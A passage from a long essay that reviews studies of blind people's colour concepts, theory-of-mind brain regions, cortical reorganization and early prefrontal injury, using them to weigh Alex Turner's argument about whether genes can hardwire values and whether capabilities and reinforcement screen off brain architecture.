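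In the third experiment, participants explained why objects have their colours. For natural things, about a third of each group said that is just how they are, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. The groups differed more over artefacts whose colour has no function, which 64% of one group and 44% of the other explained by taste.

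Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) reports that some blind participants believed polar bears were black and gave a coherent reason for it. Locke's blind man, by contrast, might have known that marigolds were "yellow" without understanding what kind of property yellow was. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation seems to convey an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

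Someone could pass part of this test with very little understanding of colour. They could predict that the next Enly will be green just by treating "green" as the name of some unknown property that gems of one kind share. Answers about stop signs are harder to explain this way. A person who says stop signs are red to be visible has to know that people detect colour at a distance, and that some colours attract more attention than others.

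### Animals, verbs and shades of red

If blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should know most about whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues tested this with animals in 2019. Twenty adults born blind and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. The researchers then measured how often sighted people chose the same words for their piles.

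| What participants sorted by | Correlation between the two groups' sortings | Average correlation of a sighted person with the sighted group | Average correlation of a blind person with the sighted group | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

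Colour was the easiest of the three to put into words, but the groups disagreed about it most. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A bat, for example, is a mammal that flies, so it probably has fur and is shaped like a bird. This works well for shape and texture but poorly for colour, since close relatives can have very different colours. The blind group's colour piles followed the animals' evolutionary relationships to some extent, while the sighted group's did not.

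Inferring an animal's appearance from its kind also misses finer distinctions. Only the sighted participants grouped the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig together by their skin. In another task, the blind group's average ranking of animals by size was nearly identical to the sighted group's, but individual blind participants agreed with a reference ranking only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants.

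Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis disputed part of the argument in a reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019). Sighted people can easily name the colour of an elephant when asked, but they may hardly ever mention it, since everyone they talk to can see it or already knows. If so, the blind participants may have known little about animal colours because nobody had told them, not because they ignore descriptions they hear. Inference would still be a good explanation for what they know about shape.

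Blind and sighted people agreed much more closely on verbs for seeing and light. Bedny and colleagues asked 25 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs were in meaning. Both groups distinguished a brief look (*peek*) from a long one (*stare*), a strong light (*blaze*) from a weak one (*glow*), and a steady light from a flash. On these verbs, the blind participants' judgements were indistinguishable from the sighted participants', and varied no more from person to person. On verbs of touch and sound, the blind participants agreed more among themselves than the sighted participants did.

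These blind adults were unusual, however. Sixteen of the 25 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all reported no cognitive or neurological disability. Eighteen had retinopathy of prematurity, and in the Swedish study more than half of the children with that condition also had autism. The results therefore show what a person can learn about sight without seeing, given plenty of education and no impairment in the rest of the brain, but not how much most blind people know.

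Colour words also come in degrees, and blind people's judgements about them reflect this. It sounds natural to call one red mug redder than another red mug, but odd to call it redder than a blue mug. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate such sentences. Both groups found "redder" most natural for comparing two red things, less natural for a red thing and a purple one, and least natural for a red thing and a blue one. The similarity of the colours affected the sighted group's ratings more.

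In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny asked how people choose a colour label for an object with more than one colour. Blueberries are pale inside, but we call them blue. Blind and sighted participants both labelled unfamiliar objects by their outside colour and their colour in daylight, but switched to the night-time colour if the object was meant for use at night. To do this, the blind participants had to consider when someone would be looking at the object, and why.

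### Differences in describing space and in the brain

The differences between blind and sighted people extend beyond colour. In *Lack of visual experience affects multimodal language production* (2023), Ezgi Mamus and colleagues had people describe movements they had only heard, such as someone walking from one place to another. Compared with sighted people, those born blind said more about the path and less about the manner of movement, and they divided the path into shorter segments with more landmarks. In *Beyond Sight* (2025), Mamus adds that blind people tend to describe space from the position of their own body instead of from above, as on a map. A blind traveller might prefer the direction "walk ten steps to the noisy intersection" to "continue to the roundabout".

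All participants in the experiment heard the same sounds, so the difference came from the participants themselves. Similarly, French and German speakers divided films into events at different points. The difference in the experiment can also easily be explained by ability, because someone who finds their way by touch and sound needs to know where each part of a route ends and has less use for an overview of the whole route.

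Touch also plays a larger part in blind people's concepts. Speed and colleagues asked 17 Dutch adults, blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted adults how much people experience various things through each sense. Both groups gave similar ratings for vision, but the blind participants gave higher ratings for touch in every category except animals. Because the question was about people in general, the similar ratings for vision show that blind people know how others perceive things, but not that vision plays the same part in blind people's own thinking.

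The clearest difference between the brains of blind and sighted people is in how they process words for colours. *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019) describes a study in which Ella Striem-Amit, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people as they listened to words. In both groups, words for things they could perceive, such as "cup", mainly engaged the inner side of the front of the temporal lobe, while abstract words such as "justice" engaged an area on its upper outer side. The word "red" engaged the same area as "cup" in sighted people, but the same area as "justice" in blind people.

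Caramazza concluded that blind people know what "red" means in much the way everyone knows what "justice" means, by learning how the word relates to other words. In Neuroscience News' *Making Sense of How the Blind 'See' Color*, Caramazza compares this to how people understand quarks, which nobody can perceive.

But some visual concepts engage the same brain regions in people born blind as in sighted people. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, scanned 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people as they judged pairs of words. In both groups, animal names produced a distinctive response in the precuneus. Words such as "sparkle" engaged the same part of the left temporal lobe in both groups, and the pattern of activity there distinguished them from words for other kinds of event. The groups still judged animals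 differently, especially birds, which the blind participants tended to rate as more alike. The researchers suggest that sighted city dwellers rely heavily on appearance to tell birds apart, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour. Some differences between blind and sighted people may therefore resemble those among sighted people with different experience.

*Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, an earlier review by Bedny and Saxe, argued that blindness changes how the brain handles sensory information but leaves concepts largely as they are. It rejected the explanation that brains are simply hardwired, because in blind people the visual areas take on other work, including language.

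This mildly supports the view that capabilities screen off architecture. People can reach much the same understanding of colour using different parts of the temporal lobe, so the location of a concept in the brain does not determine what someone can do with it. But the people compared in the scans differ in sight and experience as well as in brain organisation. Isolating the effect of brain organisation would require people with equal access to sight and language whose brains process colour words in different places, and these studies had no such group.

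### A second route to the same concept

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) examine how language could teach someone about colours that nobody has described to them. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours various objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but not the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers.

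Both groups estimated more colours for objects that benefited from them. Their estimates closely followed a separate group's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours, with correlations of 0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. Their explanations show that they sometimes reached their estimates in different ways. One sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children, and colours grab a child's attention.

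Sighted participants' estimates still matched those of other sighted people more closely than blind participants' did, and the gap was larger when they judged how much the two objects in a pair differed. So inference from purpose replaces much, but not all, of what people learn by looking. It also depends on some facts that blind people can only learn from others. For example, most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which they could not have worked out by reasoning about buses. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave broadly similar estimates, which confirms that language contains the information needed to make them.

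Blind people can therefore acquire much of the same concept through language. They seem to learn almost the full meaning of verbs of seeing this way, but not much about the colours of animals. This learning also depends on access to language. Speed and colleagues cite evidence that blind children hear largely the same language as sighted children, including highly visual words. A blind child with little access to language would presumably learn much less.

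This affects what belongs under C in the formula for screening off. Vision is a capability, but so is the ability to reason about colour, and a person can lack the first and still have much of the second. A fair test of the claim needs to record both. If we record only that someone cannot see, we will expect their concepts to differ from a sighted person's far more than they do. But if we leave out their blindness and record only what they know, we will miss that they cannot check the colour of a shirt and are less likely to group things by colour.

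People born blind can learn a lot about colour without coming to prefer any particular colour. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life share sighted people's impression that red is heavier than yellow, though more weakly. That impression goes beyond factual knowledge, but it is still a judgement about colours rather than a desire for one. Marmor's students had learned which clothes would please sighted people, and a student might choose a red shirt for that reason without caring about red. Someone can also know that people prize rubies for their colour, explain why, and predict which ruby will cost more, without having any preference for red.

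## Where blind people's brains represent other people

In people born blind, the word "red" engages a different part of the temporal lobe than it does in sighted people. In 2022 Alex Turner drew on such differences in brain organization to argue that genes cannot attach caring about others directly to each brain's learned concept of a person. If so, the caring would have to come from reinforcement, as shard theory holds.

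The argument matters for screening off because a direct attachment of this kind would be part of the brain's architecture. If it made people care without first rewarding them, it would influence their values without going through their capabilities or reinforcement signals.

### Turner's argument

Turner starts with AI. Suppose engineers want a system that values trees. They expect it to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, and they want to write a program that detects how many trees the system believes there are. But they can't write this program before training, because they don't know which parts of the network will encode trees, or how.

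The same difficulty applies to genes and the human concept of death. Genes help to build a brain that will learn what death is, but if the cortex starts out more or less random, they don't determine where the concept will form. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Turner infers that genes can't hardwire a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear, or circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status.

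Signals from the senses are different because the cells that carry them form in predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could connect a crude cute-face detector to the cells that carry signals out of the retina, and that this detector could trigger reward.

Turner then considers a way around the difficulty. Perhaps people learn to detect edges first, then shapes, and then people, and each stage forms in a similar position relative to the one before. The concept of a person would then end up in a reliable place, and a genetically specified circuit could monitor that place. Turner rejects this possibility because of blind people:

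1. People born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain.
2. Their concept of a person therefore probably forms in a very different place, relative to other areas, than it does in sighted people.
3. A circuit that monitored the usual place would miss it, so blind people would lose whatever caring the circuit produces.
4. Blind people care about others anyway.
5. Either the circuit was not an important cause of their caring, or it does not exist. Turner thinks it does not exist.

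Turner granted that evolution might have produced a detector for thoughts about people in some other way, but put the chance below 4%. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the figure to about 8%, though for a slightly different claim, that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. Turner didn't say which of Ngo's points led to the change.

In August 2022 Turner lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate. Daniel Lehrman objected that pecking develops out of movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate only discourages people from finding out how. His objection is a good reason to be wary of the word "innate", but it is weak evidence about what genes can achieve, since chicks reliably end up pecking.

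The largest change came in October 2024, when Turner raised the figure to 30% because of gradient routing. In gradient routing, the designer of a neural network chooses which parts of the network each kind of training data can change. What the network learns from that data then tends to end up in those parts, so the designer knows roughly where to find it. Turner wrote that it was unclear whether genes steer learning to particular areas of the cortex in this way, but that it seemed possible.

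### Thinking about other minds without sight

The second step of the argument is the easiest to test. One commenter doubted it because the differences in blind people's brains might not affect the concept of a person.

Nobody has found exactly where the brain stores this concept, but several regions reliably become more active when people use their theory of mind. They include the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain, and parts of the brain's inner surface at the front (the medial prefrontal cortex) and towards the back (the precuneus).

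In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009) looked for these regions in adults born blind. In one experiment, participants listened to stories about people's beliefs or about physical representations such as photographs. Photographs make a good comparison because they too can misrepresent the world, so both kinds of story require similar reasoning. In a second experiment, the stories described bodily sensations such as hunger, events without any people, or beliefs that someone had formed by seeing or hearing.

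The blind adults used the same regions as the sighted adults. In both groups, these regions responded more to beliefs than to photographs or bodily sensations. MIT News' *Thinking of you* reports that blind participants also predicted how the people in the stories felt as well as sighted participants did. This counts against the theory that we understand others only by imagining ourselves having their experience, since someone born blind can't imagine seeing a love letter.

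Equal activity across a whole region could still hide differences within it. *Thinking about seeing* (Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe, 2014) therefore reanalysed the data from nine of the blind adults and 13 sighted adults. Each participant had heard 16 short stories in which someone learned good or bad news by sight or by sound, for instance by recognizing a friend's handwriting or footsteps. In the right temporoparietal junction, the fine pattern of activity differed between stories about seeing and stories about hearing, in both blind and sighted participants.

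The pattern did not distinguish good news from bad. With so few participants, this doesn't show that the region is insensitive to how others feel. But a circuit for caring would presumably need to register whether another person is happy or suffering, and these results give no sign that the right temporoparietal junction could supply that information.

### Blind children

The similarity between blind and sighted adults' brains doesn't quite refute Turner's second step, because people begin to care about others in childhood. A circuit that produced caring would have to locate the right part of the brain at that age.

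Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children aged four to 17. The children listened to 20-second stories about people's thoughts and feelings, people's appearance and relationships, or objects. In sighted children, the usual regions responded most to thoughts and feelings and least to objects. In blind children, the average responses to the three kinds of story were too similar to tell apart. The small number of blind children doesn't fully explain this, because the expected pattern appeared in a group of 18 blindfolded sighted children.

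But when the researchers searched the areas where these regions usually lie for each child's most responsive spots, those spots responded more strongly to stories about minds than to other stories about people, by a similar margin in both groups. The researchers concluded that blind children's responses are similar in kind but weaker, and suggested that a smaller part of each region may be selective in blind children.

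This gives Turner's argument some support. A circuit that monitored a fixed spot in the brain might receive a weaker signal in a blind child than in a sighted one, but it would still receive some signal, which it would not if the concept had formed somewhere completely different. The method searched only the usual areas, however, so it could have missed a shift in where blind people's brains process thoughts about minds.

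The children's abilities differed only slightly. Outside the scanner, 12 blind children answered 70% of questions about characters' thoughts and feelings correctly, compared with 80% for 21 sighted children. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included sighted children who were slightly older or younger. Blind children did not do significantly worse on questions about what characters could see.

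Larger studies suggest that blindness delays this ability somewhat. Richardson and colleagues describe one by Brambring and Asbrock, who gave 45 blind and 37 sighted children tasks based on touch and sound. In one, children heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending and had to say what a friend who had not heard it would expect. Blind children reliably passed such tasks at about six and a half, compared with about five for sighted children. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that among children aged seven to ten, the 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 who were sighted. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability.

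The cause of blindness may matter too. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites research that found delays only in children whose blindness had neural causes, while children whose blindness came only from the eye did as well as sighted children. This is close to the comparison needed to test Martin's claim, but it concerns a capability, not a value.

### Faces and bodies

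Sighted people have an area on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds strongly to faces. It would be an obvious place for genes to attach caring about others, since faces are among the first things sighted babies learn to recognize. *Using magnetic resonance imaging to assess visual deficits* reports that the organization of the visual cortex, including this area, survives early blindness and even being born without eyes. The evidence comes largely from which areas are active together, so it shows that the area keeps its usual connections, but not that blind people use it to think about people.

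The evidence for bodies is more direct. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people felt moulds of hands and of other objects. In both groups, a brain area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responded more strongly to hands than to the other objects. The area apparently represents body parts in blind people too, using information from touch.

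Some of what the face area does depends on sight. According to *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, when people regain vision as adults after years of blindness, their visual cortex doesn't respond to faces in the usual way, and people who lose vision for just a few months in infancy have lasting difficulties with faces. Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces test the role of experience under more controlled conditions.

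Even if the second step is true, Turner's argument rules out only a circuit that is necessary for caring about other people. Turner accepts that a cute-face detector is plausible, and such a detector would receive no input in someone born blind. Blind people care about babies anyway, perhaps because a baby's voice, smell and warmth are enough, but the detector could still be important in sighted people. In the same way, a circuit that monitored the concept of a person could contribute to caring in sighted people while other causes produced it in blind people.

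### How much does the cortex reorganize?

Turner's first step is better supported, at least for the areas that normally process vision. Neuroscientists call it cortical reorganization when an area of cortex gains a new function after it loses its normal input or is injured.

*Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* reviews the main evidence. Reading Braille activates the visual cortex in blind people, and briefly disrupting this area with magnetic pulses makes it harder for them to recognize Braille letters. Speech also activates the area, and lists of real words do so more than lists of invented ones. Disrupting it causes blind people, but not sighted people, to make mistakes when they have to think of verbs. Preliminary results suggest that the response to language appears by the age of four, whether or not a child has learned Braille. People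 who lose their sight later don't seem to develop this response, even after decades of blindness.

*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* uses the Braille results to argue that the newer part of the cortex begins as a blank slate. This would support Turner's assumption that the cortex starts out more or less random.

In the most famous experiment, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the relay station that normally sends sound to the auditory cortex. By adulthood, this cortex had developed patches that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does. In a later experiment, rewired ferrets could still tell lights from sounds after researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway. They mostly stopped detecting the lights when researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

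Makin and Krakauer think neuroscientists have read too much into such results. In their view, true reorganization requires an area to receive a new kind of input, perform a computation it could not perform before, and affect behaviour by doing so. The ferrets only had to detect light, so nobody showed that they used the new map of angles. The visual and auditory areas also have similar basic circuits and may perform much the same operations on whatever signals arrive.

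They make a similar case about blind people. Many "visual" areas already respond weakly to touch and sound in sighted people, and blindness may simply strengthen these responses. In one part of the visual cortex, blind people's patterns of response to sounds from different categories of object resemble sighted people's patterns of response to pictures. Children who had dense cataracts removed at ages up to 12 could see something immediately and even experienced some visual illusions, which would be surprising if another function had taken over their visual cortex.

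They also question the Braille evidence. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the hand's touch area, even though reading by touch should depend heavily on that area. The effects of a pulse can spread to other parts of the brain, so the disruption may not have come from the visual cortex.

Deafness produces comparable changes. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at detecting motion and at locating things at the edge of their vision. The deaf cats lost their advantage in locating things when researchers cooled a part of the auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds, but not when they cooled the primary auditory cortex. The area that locates sounds in hearing cats seems to do the same task in deaf cats using vision. Profoundly deaf children can learn to understand speech through cochlear implants, especially if they receive them in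 the first year of life, so deafness does not permanently prevent the auditory system from processing sound.

Late access to language delays deaf children's understanding of false beliefs, and it seems to affect the brain too. Richardson and colleagues cite a study in which deaf children who gained access to language late were late to develop a selective response to mental states in the right temporoparietal junction.

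The opposing view remains popular. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes young cortex as "cognitively pluripotent", meaning it can take on a wide range of functions depending on the information it receives. A more recent version of this view gives more weight to the connections present at birth. This brings it closer to the view of Makin and Krakauer, who also think existing connections limit what an area can become, but the two views still differ over how new the resulting functions are.

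*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared scans of 475 infants with those of 30 blind and 50 sighted adults at rest. In sighted adults, activity in the visual cortex is more closely linked to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which handles higher thought. In blind adults, the link to the prefrontal cortex is stronger. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults, and their primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups. Part of the difference between blind and sighted adults therefore seems to come from how sight changes the brain, rather than from how blindness does.

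The outcome of this debate matters less to Turner's argument than one might expect, because the debate is about the areas that vision would normally use. Even there, the effects of blindness are uneven. Qin, Liu and colleagues found in *The Development of Visual Areas Depends Differently on Visual Experience* (2013) that blind people have unusually thick cortex in early visual areas but not in higher ones. Even if the early visual cortex can learn grammar, it doesn't follow that the regions for thinking about people have moved.

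### If the regions stay in place

So the second step is probably wrong about the broad location of thoughts about people. This removes Turner's main reason for rejecting a circuit that monitors a reliable place, but it doesn't show that such a circuit exists. As Saxe told MIT News, it remains open whether genes determine where these regions are or whether other kinds of experience, such as language, do.

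The more general argument still holds, because knowing which region represents other people is much less useful than knowing how its neurons encode them. The smallest unit in the scans contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two people may use the same patch of cortex to think about their mothers while entirely different cells become active. A circuit that registered the total activity of the temporoparietal junction might detect that its owner was thinking about someone's mind, but not whose mind it was or whether that person was a friend or an enemy. If the circuit triggered reward, people might find one another fascinating without necessarily being kind.

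The argument is strongest for particular people and for recent ideas. Genes cannot contain a description of someone's adoptive mother, so any tendency to love her has to work through something more general.

### Built-in detectors and bodily signals

Several commenters proposed ways for genes to influence learned concepts without specifying in advance where in the brain they form. One was that a simple detector could train a more sophisticated concept. A newly hatched chick has a built-in tendency to follow large, moving things nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so it learns what they look like and later follows only them. If a person or a glider is there instead, the chick may follow that. On this proposal, human babies could similarly come to love their families, starting from faces, voices or smells.

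Turner replied that imprinting uses sensory signals, which genes can already access, so it doesn't show that genes can locate a learned concept. Turner also couldn't think of a crude detector that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats. That is a reasonable challenge for abstract concepts, but a weaker one for love of family, since babies are usually in contact with at least some of their relatives.

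If the detector triggers reward, and the reward builds the value, the detector counts as one of the agent's reinforcement signals and is no exception to the screening-off claim. One commenter described another possibility, in which the detector marks the learned concept and decisions then depend directly on the marked concept. Two people with the same abilities and rewards could then come to value different things because their brains marked different concepts. That would be an exception to the claim, though nobody in the discussion had evidence that it happens.

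Another objection appeals to signals from inside the body. Animals had systems for handling hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from these older systems and learned to predict them. Someone who sees a stranger with a weapon feels their body prepare to fight or flee, and learns to avoid situations that produce this feeling. The concept of a dangerous person is then connected to an old fear system, wherever in the cortex the concept forms.

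Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this proposal, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts and doubted that it explained love for one's family. Still, the argument from blindness doesn't apply to it. Blind people's hearts race and their stomachs tighten, so the proposal predicts that they will fear and love other people even if their concepts form in unusual places.

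### The heritability of values

Many values are heritable, which is compatible with screening off but might still seem to count against Turner. Identical twins tend to have more similar attitudes and preferences than fraternal twins, which suggests that genetic differences contribute. If genes can make one person more religious or ambitious than another, they seem to have some way of acting on those values.

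Turner and Pope accept that genes influence values. Pope wrote that they were not arguing for "some extreme form of blank-slatism", and that the question was how genes have the effects they clearly do. For example, genes could make some people find loud noise more unpleasant than others do. Those people might come to prefer quiet evenings at home to parties, although no gene refers to parties. A twin study would correctly report that the preference was heritable.

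One commenter suggested a better test, looking for a genetic change that affects only one value. If a gene altered only how its carriers thought about seeking power, a general difference in reward or learning could not easily explain it. The commenter recognized that it would be hard to show the gene had no other effects. Another commenter cited sexual orientation, where twin studies and the effect of having older brothers suggest influences from before birth. But these influences could still work through what a person later finds rewarding.

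Ordinary heritability therefore doesn't refute Turner's argument. Nor can twin studies usually test screening off, because they don't measure what each twin finds rewarding.

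## People with similar abilities and unusual brains

A few people lack a large part of the brain but can perceive and do what most people can, using different tissue. This makes them a better test of Martin's claim than blind people. If capabilities and reinforcement signals screen off architecture, these people should value much the same things as anyone else with a similar upbringing.

### Language without the usual tissue

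In 2016 a woman researchers call EG emailed a scientist at MIT with the subject line "I have an interesting brain". She had grown up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She learned the lobe was missing only at 25, when doctors treating her for depression scanned her brain. Most people rely heavily on this lobe to understand language, and health professionals had told EG that her vocabulary should be no better than a fifth-grader's.

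In *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language*, Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022) tested EG in her fifties. She scored at the 98th percentile on verbal intelligence and the 79th on non-verbal intelligence, and got 99% on a grammar test. She had a postgraduate degree and had learned Russian as an adult. The only language problem she reported was bad spelling. When she read sentences in the scanner, her right hemisphere responded much as the left does in most people. Her intact left frontal lobe responded to arithmetic but not to language.

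*The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere. She had no cognitive or linguistic impairment and processed language in her right hemisphere. Both she and EG had areas on the right side of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, that responded to language. These areas normally exchange signals with the left hemisphere, so even very unusual brains may keep some of the usual organization.

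Larger groups show a similar shift. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* reports that people who had a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth later did well on tests of word structure and sentence comprehension, and that they processed sentences in right-hemisphere regions that mirror the usual ones on the left.

But these are the better outcomes. Most people who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong difficulties with movement, thinking or behaviour, according to Makin and Krakauer. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that such children often score below their peers on language tests well into middle childhood, though much of the gap is due to epilepsy, and those without it have subtle deficits at most. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that people with only one hemisphere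 are worse at recognizing words and faces. Those with normal abilities may therefore have had unusually good support or unusually mild damage.

The studies of language don't report what these people prefer, how they judge right and wrong, or whom they are attached to. EG wrote that the research on her brain "does not tell others who I am". *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) comes closer by studying emotion and social cognition in people with one intact hemisphere, but someone can be good at recognizing what others feel without caring about it. *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* notes that direct tests of moral thinking are also scarce after early damage to other parts of the brain. EG and people like her are therefore good evidence that different tissue can produce the same capabilities, but hardly any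 evidence about values.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy

The strongest apparent counterexample to Martin's claim comes from people whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, was injured very early in life. Many of them have normal intelligence but treat other people badly from childhood.

Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton published the first detailed case in 1948, and Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues retell it in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (2009). J.P., born in 1912, was wandering more than a mile from home by the age of two or three, with no fear of getting lost. Whippings from his father made no difference. Other children disliked him, his school expelled him, and he later stole cars for joyrides and could not keep a job for more than a few months. His intelligence was about average. A surgeon who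 opened his skull in 1933 found fluid and no visible cortex in the space for the right frontal lobe, and a shrunken left frontal lobe.

To find out whether J.P. was typical, Anderson and colleagues studied all seven patients in their University of Iowa registry whose brain damage was mainly in the prefrontal cortex and had occurred by about the age of five. A neuropsychologist who knew the purpose of the study rated how well each patient met ordinary social expectations, including obeying rules and not burdening others.

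| Patient | Age at injury | IQ | Social impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before birth | 84 | Severe |
| 2 | Birth | 96 | Severe |
| 3 | 7 days | 71 | Severe |
| 4 | 3 months | 98 | Severe |
| 5 | 16 months | 99 | Severe |
| 6 | 4 years 8 months | 106 | Severe |
| 7 | 5 years 2 months | 93 | None |

Seven comparison patients had injured other parts of the brain in childhood. Three of them had a mild social impairment and none had a severe one. The two adults among them had college degrees, jobs and spouses, while none of the three adults with prefrontal damage could live independently. Low intelligence doesn't explain the difference, since the one patient with prefrontal damage and no social impairment had a lower IQ than four of the six who were impaired.

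The same laboratory described two such patients in detail in 1999, probably two of these seven. A vehicle hit one, a woman, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole, lied and attacked people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other, a man, lost part of his right frontal lobe to tumour surgery at three months. He stole, threatened people and neglected his child. Both had attentive, educated parents and well-adjusted siblings, so their upbringing probably doesn't explain their behaviour.

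When the researchers gave these two patients moral dilemmas, both thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as a child of about ten might. People who injure the same area as adults behave differently. The laboratory had studied more than 25 such patients, who often made poor decisions but generally did not steal or attack people, and could still explain social rules.

A 2014 group study more systematically compared early and late injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. It included eight people who had injured this area by the age of 16, six who had injured it as adults, nine with early damage elsewhere, and 12 healthy people (Ulu, *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*, 2014). The participants judged 50 imagined actions (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, 2014). Some of these broke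 a moral rule for the person's own benefit, such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss.

The people with early ventromedial injuries approved of such actions more often than any other group, and those injured before the age of five approved most often. Healthy people and people injured as adults rarely approved. But the early-injured group answered like the others when asked whether to lie to save people from physical harm. They seem to have cared somewhat about other people's welfare but given it too little weight against their own interests. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight patients and the actions were imagined, but the result agrees with the case reports.

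### Were their abilities really the same?

If an IQ score described a person's capabilities well enough, these patients would be strong evidence against the claim. Even if we already knew someone's IQ, learning that their prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy would greatly improve our predictions of how they treat others.

However, IQ is only a coarse measure of ability. Both of the 1999 patients failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and the woman also had trouble learning a sorting rule from feedback. In the later group, the six patients with severe social impairments were all highly impulsive, and the seventh was not. Some of the stealing and fighting may therefore reflect poor self-control in people who wanted to behave better.

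Impulsiveness is a less convincing explanation for the answers to the imagined scenarios. Someone who can't resist hitting an annoying boss might still say it's wrong, but the early-injured patients were more likely to say it was fine.

### Does the damage work through reinforcement?

A defender of the claim can reply that the damage changed what these children learned from reward and punishment. When a child grabs a toy, the other child may cry and a parent may scold. If these reactions have less effect on a child with prefrontal damage, that child will develop different values from the same upbringing. The damage would then affect values through reinforcement signals, which Martin's claim allows. The Iowa researchers favour a similar explanation, in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex enables children to learn that selfish acts are unpleasant. This explanation also covers why adult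 injuries do less harm to moral judgement, since most adults have already learned this.

This reply could account for any unusual value by attributing it to an unusual signal that nobody had measured, and then no evidence could count against it. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a boy born with a malformation in this area, whose parents would punish him only to see him do the same thing the next day. He scored 9 on a measure of callousness, while each of the three siblings tested scored 1. His verbal IQ was 94 and his non-verbal IQ 116. But if the only evidence that punishment doesn't work on B.W. is that he keeps misbehaving, then saying it doesn't work only redescribes his behaviour. B.W. is also an imperfect case because he had epilepsy, and surgery later revealed abnormal cells in his left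 amygdala, a structure involved in fear.

An independent check has to measure how people respond to reward and punishment in a setting unrelated to morality. The Iowa researchers did this in 1999 with a card game in which some decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Healthy people learn to avoid those decks and begin to sweat slightly before they choose a risky card. The two patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand.

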